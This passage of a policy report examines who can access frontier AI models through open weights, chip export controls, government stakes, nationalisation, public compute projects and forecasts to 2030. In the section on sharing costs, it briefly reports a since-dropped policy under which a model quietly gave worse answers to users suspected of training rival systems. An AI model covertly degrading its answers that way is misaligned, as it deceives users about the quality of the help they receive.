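Moonshot published the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights on 4 November, after the proposal, which supports the milder reading for now. But other countries' access would depend heavily on a decision in Beijing. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, considers what a closure would mean for countries that want AI under their own control. The United States could also cut off access. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

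A publisher can also make its terms less generous without withdrawing its weights. In *Podcast #21* (Lambert 2026), Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand compared open licences with revenue-share licences, which entitle the publisher to part of what others earn from the model. A model under a revenue-share licence could still pass the test for public access, because other companies would be allowed to host it, but they would have to charge more.

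### The software that runs open models

Running a model's weights requires software. One of the most popular programs for doing this on ordinary computers is llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 as an alternative to the cloud. It stores each weight with fewer digits so that a small model fits in a laptop's memory, with some loss of quality.

*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examined 7,681 changes that the project had accepted by March 2026. Unaffiliated individuals wrote about 65% of the changes at first and about 30% by 2026. Roughly 800 changes supported Nvidia's chips, more than for any other hardware maker and almost twice as many as for Apple. In February 2026, Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models.

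Lee and colleagues conclude that control has moved to chip makers, Hugging Face and a few core programmers. That is true of day-to-day decisions, but anyone can still copy the code and develop it separately, as programmers did with Berkeley's Unix. The bigger danger is probably neglect, because the program needs constant changes to support new models, and volunteers would struggle to keep up if Hugging Face stopped paying for that work.

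### Security and scarce chips

American officials have cited national security as a reason to control frontier models, most directly in the June directive against Fable 5, so this condition clearly holds. Whether control can work depends on how scarce the inputs are, and AI's closest equivalent to fissile material is the advanced chip.

Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Yet Chinese companies have stayed within a few months of the frontier with about a seventh of America's computing power, which suggests that a shortage of chips constrains AI developers much less than a shortage of plutonium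 constrains bomb-makers.

This is partly because Chinese developers rented Nvidia chips in other countries. Since 19 November, the Commerce Department has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

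That would greatly affect the lag. If a publisher's model is two months behind at release and its next model follows six months later, the lag peaks at eight months. If the next model takes a year, the lag peaks at fourteen months, and the first model counts as near the frontier for only four months out of twelve. Other Chinese publishers could fill some of the gap, but they face the same rule.

Chip controls affect only future models. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export rules aimed at already public weights have to work at other points in the supply chain.

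### Users, crises and legal levers

Organised users were the condition most closely linked to public access in the historical cases, but there is little evidence of them in frontier AI. One customer sued over the June directive. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and many start-ups and research institutions that depend on Chinese weights would have reason to protest if those weights disappeared. None of this compares with the chambers of commerce and newspapers that pressed for a state telegraph in Britain. Customers have had little reason to organise because several suppliers compete and prices are falling. That could change quickly if the suppliers all restricted access at once.

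A crisis is hard to assess before it happens, but so far nobody has changed the terms of access because of a war or a shortage of public money. Private investors pay for frontier models, so a crash would leave developers short of private money, and they might ask governments for help. A serious cyberattack is another possible crisis. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), written for Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues argue that open weights have already made such an attack easier.

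Governments have legal power over access to frontier AI. The United States has used export law to restrict hosted models and chips, and China is preparing similar rules. Such rules can stop a supplier from serving someone, but they can't require it to serve anyone. Governments and funders used different powers to open access in the past: Congress controlled Landsat's contract, research funders set conditions on their grants, and competition law made AT&T connect its rivals.

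| Driver | Frontier AI in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Costly rival | No. Several private companies compete, but each has to keep paying for new models | Like the past |
| Easy to copy | Partly. Users never receive closed models, yet large developers match them within months | Unlike the past |
| Security | Yes. Officials cite it for both models and chips | Like the past |
| Organised users | Weak so far | Unknown |
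| Crisis | None so far | Unknown |
| Legal lever | Yes, for restricting access only | Like the past |

If frontier AI counts as easy to copy and its users as not organised, these answers exactly match one historical case, encryption under export control. Those controls lasted 24 years, until software companies organised against them and access became public. But anyone with a personal computer could write strong encryption, while only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Export controls on chips may therefore slow new open models, even though export controls on encryption never slowed new ciphers.

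## Could governments own or provide frontier AI?

A government that wanted to guarantee access to frontier models would need a tool other than export rules. The term "public ownership" often covers several tools that affect access very differently.

| Instrument | What the government does | What changes for someone the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the profits | Holds stock in the developer, or taxes it, and spends the money | Nothing |
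| Duty to serve | Makes a private developer sell to anyone at a controlled price | They can complain to a regulator or a court |
| Publicly run model | Trains or hosts a model beside the private ones | They can use the public model, if it is good enough |
| Full nationalisation | Takes over the developers | It depends on the law that the legislature passes |

### Why shares give nobody access

Owning a large stake in an AI company may bring little control over it, as Anthropic's largest outside investors show. The company's shares began trading in November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, in a class of stock that shares in profits but has no vote on general matters. The co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors, and a separate trust elects the other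 four. Amazon's and Google's shares gave them no right to early access to Mythos Preview. They got it by joining Project Glasswing, as Apple and JPMorganChase did.

A government with a small stake would be in a similar position. It could hand out its share of the profits to citizens, but a dividend from Anthropic would give them no new right to use Claude.

### The American proposals of 2026

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman first suggested public stakes in AI companies to Trump in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" that would invest in AI companies and pay the proceeds to citizens. The proposal was modeled on Alaska's state fund, which invests oil revenue and pays out the proceeds in the same way.

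In early June, Senator Bernie Sanders called for the public to own half of the big AI companies. A few days later, Trump told reporters that a public stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). People in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%. *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 10 June that Trump planned to meet technology executives about the idea, but that the executives had reportedly received no invitations.

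Trump wanted voluntary stakes, but a bill that Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June would make them compulsory. According to its summary, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Companies with other lines of business would have to split off their AI business. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list supplied by Congress, and the commission would hold and vote the shares. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000.

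On 2 July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had offered the US government 5% of its shares. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. A 5% annual dividend on that stake would come to about $6 per American. OpenAI wanted other developers to give up similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would take part. An unnamed source told Reuters that the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake.

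Very little has come of this. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the OpenAI talks as very preliminary and said a deal would probably need an act of Congress. No agreement appears to have followed. Roll Call (2026) said Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. When Anthropic sold $26 billion of stock privately alongside its public offering in November, all seven buyers were technology companies.

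The administration has bought into other industries more easily. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts about 30 announced deals, including one for 10% of the chipmaker Intel. But Intel needed money, and the government could convert grants it was already giving the company into shares. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so Washington has little to offer it except friendlier treatment.

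The companies may want friendlier treatment. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) argues that a fund could shield them from regulation and competition. *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (Axios, 2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which would give the government a reason to help that company grow. The government would also have a financial interest in decisions about whether to hold back a model.

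Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, defend public stakes because such stakes could give citizens some say over how a few companies change work and public life. They object that Trump made his deals with almost no public debate. Their argument supports a stake with votes, such as the one in Sanders's bill. Even that bill does not list access to AI among its commission's goals, which are worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The commission could perhaps press for cheaper service in the name of fair competition, but lower prices would reduce the value of the shares that pay for the dividend.

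### A duty to serve

A duty to serve deals with access directly. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should recognise access to AI as a civil right. It notes that the EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers but gives citizens no right of access. Its moral argument is that developers trained their models on knowledge the public produced, so the results should not go only to people who can pay. Patents and copyrights expire for a similar reason, and public libraries lend books to everyone.

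The obvious reply is that someone who learns from library books may still charge for what she writes. Crowcroft and colleagues also make the more practical argument that shortages of energy and network capacity will force companies to ration. Their estimate of future demand, 88 billion requests a second, is hard to believe because it assumes that 1.47 billion people's phones each send 60 requests a second at the same time. But rationing does happen, and Moonshot's customers experienced it in July.

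No country has yet written such a duty for frontier models, and it would be harder to write than the telephone version. The law would have to specify which model a company must offer, or the company could comply by offering an old one. It would also have to control the price, which the law on EOSAT's Landsat images did not do. Someone would have to decide which requests a company may refuse as dangerous. A duty on Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the government ordered the restriction. The law would have protected customers only if it had also limited the government's power to suspend a model.

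### The case for nationalisation and the replies

Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singapore bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, argued in May 2026 for nationalising parts of the AI industry. *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026) sets out their reasoning and rejects most of it.

Their first argument is that advanced AI could help someone attack a power grid or design a lethal pathogen, and that states control nuclear technology because it has both peaceful and catastrophic uses. Khanna answers that a state can fence off a reactor, whereas AI is code that has already spread to millions of laptops. That is much less true of frontier models than of older ones. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear-related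 goods that suppliers control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Khanna accepts that the nuclear analogy has some force for the most capable models.

A better reply is that governments can control a dangerous technology without owning it. Private companies have owned American nuclear reactors under federal licence since the 1950s. The danger argument therefore supports strict licensing at least as well as it supports nationalisation.

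Baig and Annett also worry that a handful of companies will turn economic power into political power. Public ownership would move that power from shareholders to whoever runs the government. Adam Thierer makes a version of this objection in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warning of dangers to speech and freedom. An independent commission like the one Sanders proposes would partly address this concern, though the president would still nominate its members.

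They also argue that the public deserves part of the return as a matter of fairness, because public money paid for much of the research behind AI and the models learned from everybody's writing. Even if they are right, a tax would provide that return without the state running a laboratory. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation for this reason.

### The case against nationalisation and the replies

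Thierer mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which technical ideas will work, and that competing companies find out by trying them. Under government ownership, officials would choose which companies and methods to support. Khanna makes a similar point and expects nationalised laboratories to produce safer but slower and less capable AI.

The best evidence that governments could develop frontier AI is that they have run successful technical projects before. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb, and publicly funded laboratories kept up with Celera in the race to sequence the human genome. However, the genome project sped up after Celera entered, and a state that nationalised every developer would remove such competition. People who fear catastrophic misuse might welcome slower progress, but it would help only if developers abroad slowed down too, and the best Chinese open models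 are a few months behind.

Thierer counts equity stakes as "soft" nationalisation and rejects them on the same grounds. This goes too far, because a shareholder without votes, like Amazon at Anthropic, cannot choose which research the company pursues.

Khanna also objects that "AI" covers chips, data centres, frontier models and thousands of small software companies, and that the argument from danger applies only to frontier models. He is right, but Baig and Annett proposed nationalising only parts of the industry. His point about Singapore matters more for access, because Singapore has no frontier developer to nationalise. Neither do most other countries, so nationalisation could not give their citizens a frontier model.

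The price would be a serious obstacle for the United States. If a half stake in the qualifying companies is worth $7 trillion, buying them outright would cost $14 trillion, about twice what the federal government spends in a year. The British telegraph purchase of 1870 suggests that the price would rise once the government announced its interest. Sanders's stock tax avoids a purchase, but opponents call it expropriation and would sue.

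Nationalisation would not determine who can use the models either. Britain's state telegraph served everyone because Parliament set out to make it cheaper and extend it. The American government owned all the country's fissile material after 1946 and kept it from almost everyone. A government that took over AI developers because their models were good at hacking would probably be closer to the American case.

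### What public money has built so far

In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, one of the most ambitious models any public body has trained. They published its weights, code and data recipes. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than a thousand languages.

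By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For Apertus that gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Belfield puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, so Apertus used less than a third of the computing of a model OpenAI had released two and a half years earlier, in 2023. Apertus's developers reported that it rivalled other open-weight models on multilingual tests, but it was far from the frontier.

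The American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), gives researchers and teachers free computing time rather than running a model for the public. Its pilot began in January 2024, and companies have donated much of the computing time. The task force that designed NAIRR asked for $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot has run on far less. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia together promised $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for scientists.

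Europe has spread its money across many projects. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, list publicly supported models for French, Finnish, Swedish, Italian and Norwegian, among other languages. They judge that this left no project with enough computing power to train a frontier model. The largest current effort, OpenEuroLLM, has a budget of about €37 million.

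The EU's planned "gigafactories" would be much larger. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven of these computing centres for about €30 billion, with private investors expected to supply much of the money. The Commission originally planned about 100,000 advanced chips for each site.

### How far a public budget goes

Estimates of a frontier model's cost are rough. If the $130 million computing cost of training Gemini Ultra in 2023 had tripled every year, a training run in 2026 would cost about $3.5 billion. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, also puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions.

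| Public effort | Approximate budget | Share of one $3.5 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, which built Apertus | $25 million grant | 0.7% |
| OpenEuroLLM | $43 million | 1.2% |
| Allen Institute award | $152 million | 4% |
| NAIRR, as its task force proposed | $2.6 billion over six years | 74% |
| EU gigafactories, as planned | $35 billion | Ten runs |

The Swiss project also received about ten million hours of chip time, which might have doubled its budget at market prices. Costs may have grown more slowly than assumed. If they had only doubled each year, a run would cost about $1 billion, and the Allen Institute's award would cover 15% of it. Even so, a run would cost about seven to forty times a typical public project's budget, and a developer has to pay again for the next model.

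Only the gigafactory money is large enough, and it is for buildings and chips. A site with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if training used a third of that capacity. That is 13 times the total used to train GPT-4. In 2024, Belfield cited a projection that the largest runs could reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, nearly 800 times what the site could perform. Faster chips would narrow the gap considerably, but Europe would also have to reserve a whole site for one model for months, after years of dividing its computing among many users.

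Running a model is much cheaper than training one. A public service that gave each of 340 million Americans a million tokens a month would cost about $530 million a year at $0.13 per million tokens, the average price of open models. The best open models cost more than average, and someone who ran AI agents all day would use far more than a million tokens a month. At ten times the price, the service would still cost only $5.3 billion a year.

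A government could provide near-frontier access without training a model, by hosting someone else's published weights and giving a public body a legal mandate to keep the service open. This would pass the test for public access as long as the model stayed within six months of the frontier. In December 2026 the best candidate was Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that an American agency would be unlikely to offer to the public. The service would also rely on publishers continuing to release new weights.

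### Proposals to share the cost

Tan and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that promote public AI, argue that open models need this kind of support. Unlike Linux, a large model needs costly hardware before anyone can use it, let alone improve it. Companies that host models also keep the usage records, which help them improve the next version. And a company can stop publishing weights at any time.

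They therefore want public money to run and refine models as well as train them, and public institutions to host them. Private companies would make commitments on openness and safety, either voluntarily or because the law required it. Moonshot and Amazon have published strong models without waiting for public funds, which weakens the claim that open AI cannot compete without public money, but the worry remains about what happens if these companies stop. A small non-profit service already hosts Apertus, but no government has given a public body the mandate and permanent budget to serve everyone.

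Konwinski proposes a research commons, where scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing and have access to the best models. He cites a policy that allowed Anthropic to quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic dropped it after researchers objected. He also compares AI to the internet and its open protocols, but the comparison is weaker on cost because anyone could copy a protocol for free.

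Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, and hopes that scarcity would lead researchers to better methods. So far the idea is a resolution from a meeting of researchers, and it still needs a funder, a supply of chips and an agreement from the leading developers to let outsiders study their models. The commons would serve researchers first, so most people would gain access only if it also published a near-frontier model or ran one for them.

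Belfield's plan is the only one of the three that aims to build frontier models. The United States, its allies and private companies would train them together at highly secure sites. They would start with a pilot, increase the investment if it worked, and then bring the remaining frontier projects into the partnership. Members would join partly to get advanced chips. He argues that a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than one led by a single company or country.

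If the partnership absorbed the remaining projects, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would give up training frontier models independently, which is close to nationalisation by several governments at once. The partnership could license its models to companies on condition that they served all comers. That licence would create the right of access, and without it the partners could keep the models to themselves. The plan also needs a treaty, more pooled money than any allied AI project has had, and allies who trust Washington not to cut them off, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026.

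## How likely is each outcome by the end of 2030?

No government has yet approved the money and the legal mandate to provide its citizens with a frontier model, so in 2030 most people will probably still depend on what companies sell and governments allow. Several groups have forecast whether that will change, and most of their forecasts are now old enough to check against what has happened.

### How the published forecasts have fared

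In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts and built five scenarios for AI in 2030. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) scores each one from 1 to 5 for access. Three score 1 and two score 5, so none resembles December 2026, when anyone can buy a strong model but only approved users get the best ones for security work. The office deliberately chose extremes to test policies against. It correctly expected a few large technology companies to dominate frontier AI for the next few years.

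The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), updated in June, gives a middling 3 for access to one scenario, in which the frontier stays concentrated while the models behind it become cheap and common. The report does not estimate how likely any scenario is. No expert panel seems to have published odds on the future of open-weight models.

*Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, predicted that the US government would tighten its control over AI companies one policy at a time and take them over only as a last resort. Events have fitted this well. The export directive of June 2026, the staggered release of GPT-5.6 and the voluntary testing framework all gave officials influence over releases without any change of ownership. But the prediction was fairly safe, because it covers almost any government action short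 of nationalisation.

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is much easier to get wrong. In it, the fictional company OpenBrain withholds its best model from the public in early 2027, partly because the model is dangerous and partly to use it for research. A cabinet member suggests nationalising the company, but the president adds security requirements to its contract instead.

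Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, earlier than the scenario's date, but it gave partners access at once and put a model of the same class on general sale two months later. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) may explain this difference from the scenario. Progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. But the scenario had put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind, and the actual gap between the top American companies was two months at most. A company nine months ahead can keep its best model to itself, but one that is a month ahead will lose customers if it does.

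*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author of the scenario, predicted that AI's strong hacking ability would get governments involved and lead to restrictions on open-source models. Governments did get involved in June 2026, but the restrictions have not followed, since Washington considered banning open weights that summer and decided against it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger claim in June 2024, that open models would fade and secret methods would give America a lasting lead. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) graded this "Wrong" in June 2026, when open models were three to six months behind closed ones. His prediction of a formal government project to build human-level AI by 2027 or 2028 was still unresolved. One commenter objected that open models were a long way behind and that investors clearly believed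 in the closed companies' advantage. The scorecard replied that keeping a model secret delays rivals by some months but doesn't stop them.

### Odds on nationalisation

Forecasts of government takeovers differ enormously, partly because they answer different questions.

| Question | Who gave the odds, and when | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Will a top American AI company be nationalised by 2030? | Manifold users, around January 2025 | 42% |
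| Will the US or Britain nationalise any frontier developer by 2035? | Manifold users, around January 2025 | 44% |
| Will OpenAI be nationalised, or come under the Defense Production Act, by mid-2030? | Manifold users, around January 2025 | 32% |
| If the US builds a certain kind of advanced AI first, by 2035, will a government-led project have built it? | A workshop of 11 people, around 2025 | 34% |
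| On the same condition, will a nationalised company have built it? | The same workshop | 4% |
| Will the US government take a stake in OpenAI? | Bettors, early June 2026 | 14%, then 64% within days |

The first three figures come from Manifold, where users bet play money, on the question *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* and the questions listed beside it. The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private companies' production. The first two figures are barely consistent, because the second question covers five more years, a second country and more companies, yet its figure is only two points higher. Probably few people were trading on both.

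Anderson-Samways and Delaney ran the workshop, described in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They first showed the participants how the computer, the atomic bomb and earlier AI breakthroughs were developed. The experts put the probability of government leadership at 40% on average and the forecasters at 28%, with an average 90% confidence interval of 11% to 61%. Participants rated a government-led consortium of companies the most likely form, at 14%. These forecasts concern who builds the first system to reach a threshold the report calls AIR-10, not who may use it afterwards.

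The last row shows the risk of reading too much into political news. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* noted at the time that statements, not legislation, had driven much of the jump, and no deal had followed by December.

None of these forecasts covers the test set out earlier, which is whether an ordinary adult can use a near-frontier model and on what terms. The historical cases give a starting point for estimating that.

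### How often past arrangements ended

An exit rate is the number of arrangements that ended divided by the combined years that all the arrangements ran. For example, five exits in a combined 120 years is a rate of about 4% a year. If the rate stays constant, the chance of an exit within four years is 1 − exp(−rate × 4), or about 15% in this example.

This method gives ten exits in a combined 631 years across the 17 historical arrangements. Arrangements still in force in December 2026 count toward the years but not the exits.

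| Group | Exits | Years | Annual rate | Chance of exit in four years | If AI runs 3 times faster | 5 times faster | 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All arrangements | 10 | 631 | 1.6% | 6% | 17% | 27% | 47% |
| Enclosed | 5 | 170 | 2.9% | 11% | 30% | 44% | 69% |
| Public | 3 | 398 | 0.8% | 3% | 9% | 14% | 26% |
| Middle or settled mix | 2 | 63 | 3.2% | 12% | 32% | 47% | 72% |

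The last row matters most because the United States is in the middle now, but it also has the weakest support because it rests on two exits. The 90% confidence interval for its annual rate runs from about 0.6% to 10%, which gives a four-year chance of between 2% and 33%, even before any allowance for speed.

Some of the exits also changed little for users. For example, households still had a regulated telephone service after AT&T's break-up, which counts as an exit. In the other direction, the rows leave out two open periods that ended in enclosure, the cheap Landsat sales of the 1970s and the loose Unix licences before 1979, because each came before the first row of its history.

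How much faster AI changes than the telegraph did is a matter of judgement. AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete at least ten times as fast as older infrastructure, since AI chips last one to three years and railway tracks lasted forty. Legislatures have not sped up. Parliament bought the telegraph within months of the government's proposal, while Congress has discussed AI for years without passing a law on who may hold back a model. Assuming that AI moves four times as fast as the telegraph, as a compromise between these two rates, gives a 40% chance that the United States will have left the unstable middle by the end of 2030.

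### From the historical rate to AI

The probabilities in this section are this report's own estimates for the United States on 31 December 2030, under the test set out earlier.

Both historical exits from a middle led to public access, but two exits are too few to settle the direction. The calculation therefore starts with the 40% split evenly between enclosure and public access, and the enclosure share split evenly between companies and the state. Each later row shows the running total after one adjustment.

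| Step | Private enclosure | State enclosure | Public | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| AI access has no expiry date | 8 | 8 | 16 | 68 |
| Officials have security reasons and powers that only restrict | 8 | 17 | 16 | 59 |
| Open models are close to meeting the public test | 8 | 17 | 24 | 51 |
| Chip rules, Beijing and unorganised users | 8 | 17 | 15 | 60 |

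Both of the past middles that ended had an end date from the start. Nothing forces a decision about AI on any particular date, so the first adjustment lowers the chance of leaving the middle by a fifth.

The second adjustment raises the probability of state enclosure by nine percentage points. In four cases in the historical table, governments had the legal power to act and faced no pressure from organised users, and three of those cases ended in enclosure. American officials are in that position now. Each model with better hacking skills also gives them a new reason to act, and the owners of Landsat and Unix had no such recurring reason.

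The third and fourth work in opposite directions. By the measure used earlier, the best American open model was only about two months short of the standard for public access, so a modest improvement would be enough. But the November rule on renting chips could slow the Chinese publishers, and Beijing may stop them from releasing weights. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which tighter chip controls and less distillation give democracies a commanding lead, and another in which Chinese developers stay near the frontier. Anthropic would profit from the first, but it is right that the lag depends on chip controls and distillation. Organised users could defend open weights against a ban, but so far there are hardly any.

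Two considerations about private enclosure roughly cancel out. Competition discourages developers from withholding models, but developers gain more from using their models in-house as those models speed up AI research. Neither the historical table nor the exit rate reflects the pace of progress, although the science office's 2026 scenarios link faster progress to more concentrated control and slower progress to a smaller gap between open and closed models.

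| Outcome on 31 December 2030 | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Private enclosure | 8% | 3–15% |
| State enclosure | 17% | 8–30% |
| Public access | 15% | 6–28% |
| Continuing middle | 60% | 41–78% |

The range for the middle comes from repeating the same calculation with AI moving seven times, or only twice, as fast as past infrastructure. The other ranges are judgements. The middle includes cases where the terms of access stop changing but nobody has a right to them. In most countries outside the United States, state enclosure is perhaps five percentage points more likely, because the US government could cut off foreigners while letting Americans keep access. It tried to do this in June 2026.

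### The likeliest path to each outcome

**A continuing middle** requires the fewest new events. In this outcome, developers would show each new model to officials, release it to selected partners, and put it on general sale some weeks later. Security teams would apply for versions with fewer blocks. Chinese and American publishers would keep releasing weights, but usually a little too late or from too few countries to meet the test for public access. Whether or not Congress passed a law on safety testing, customers turned away by a company would have nowhere to complain.

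**State enclosure** would most likely begin with a cyberattack that stops an essential service for days and that investigators trace to a publicly available model. There is perhaps a 35% chance of that by the end of 2028. If it happens, there is a 50% chance that an emergency directive or a new law makes government approval compulsory before release. There is then a 45% chance that approvals take long enough, and cover enough models, to leave the public more than six months behind the frontier in 2030. Multiplied together, these give about 8%. Routes without an attack, including a sudden jump in ability, add another nine points. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that such jumps and governments' perceptions of risk would decide whether either country takes total control.

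**Public access** would probably come through open weights. That would require a Chinese publisher to still be releasing near-frontier models in 2030 (40%), a publisher under another government to be doing the same (40%, given the first), and American law to let companies host both (80%). Together these give 13%. Another two points, for a total of 15%, cover a duty to serve or a public service.

A crash could help public access in two ways. In the science office's "Open Frontier" scenario, progress slows after 2028 because a conflict interrupts the supply of chips. Businesses switch to cheaper open models, and the leading companies' valuations fall. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposes that the government take over those two companies if investors abandon them. Publicly owned laboratories could serve everyone,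 though they would still need a law requiring it.

**Private enclosure** is the hardest outcome to reach, because every company near the frontier would have to withhold its best models at the same time. In the most likely sequence, one developer finds that its newest model is worth more for its own research than as a product. Its rivals reach the same conclusion, and all of them sell only older models to the public. Chinese developers also fall behind, because they can't distil models they can't access. By 2030 the best model on general sale is more than six months behind the best private one. High prices could have the same effect if the best models needed so much computing that only companies could afford them.

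### A split result

Governments and approved companies could get the strongest models while everyone else uses models some months behind. In one version, the science office's "Take-Off" scenario, a partnership between the American government and its leading companies controls the best systems. Close allies get limited access several months later, and the public gets the systems several months after that. Leading developers have stopped publishing weights, and the public's models trail the frontier by around six months but stay fairly cheap.

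The six-month lag in that world is exactly the limit in the access test, so a change of one month would move it between the middle and enclosure. The split result can therefore fall under any of the four outcomes, depending on how long the lag is and whether the models left for the public come with any guarantee.

There is about a 55% chance (range 35–70%) of a split at the end of 2030, meaning that developers or officials routinely reserve the strongest disclosed models for approved users for at least three months. The gap between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 was about two months, so a split would be a modest extension of what has already happened. Of the 55 points, about 27 come from the unstable middle, 22 from enclosure and 6 from public access. Almost any enclosure would involve a split, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

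The science office notes that a split would be worse if progress is fast, because a six-month lag would then matter more.

### A legislated halt

Lawmakers could also stop frontier AI from advancing. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, described the bill as forthcoming and cited recent cases in which AI companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems.

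In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence and a pause on developing advanced AI. The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had written rules for reviewing models, but the summary gives no date for that. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The United States would seek agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence.

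The definition is broader than the name suggests, covering any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. A regulator might decide that the ban covers models already on sale, which would take away access that people already had.

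A pause on development alone would affect access differently. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and open-weight publishers in countries without a pause would have time to catch up. That might bring the United States closer to public access than it is now. If China did not pause, the frontier would move there, and Americans would depend on what Chinese companies chose to release.

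A treaty could also lead to a halt. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime with China.

The chance that either kind of halt is in force in the United States at the end of 2030 is about 4% (range 1–8%). A ban would need both houses of Congress and a president's signature. Trump opposed federal AI legislation as recently as September, and his successor will have less than two years in office before the end of 2030. A disaster could quickly change the odds. The probabilities of the four outcomes already include this 4%, since a halt could leave access in any of them.

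### Signs that should change the estimates

The table lists signs that would change the forecast to 2030 and how many percentage points to add or subtract if each appears. These adjustments don't simply add up if several signs appear together. The two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions also lists in advance what would change its grades. For instance, its verdict on open source goes back to "Open" if the gap passes about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

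| Sign | Private enclosure | State enclosure | Public | Middle |
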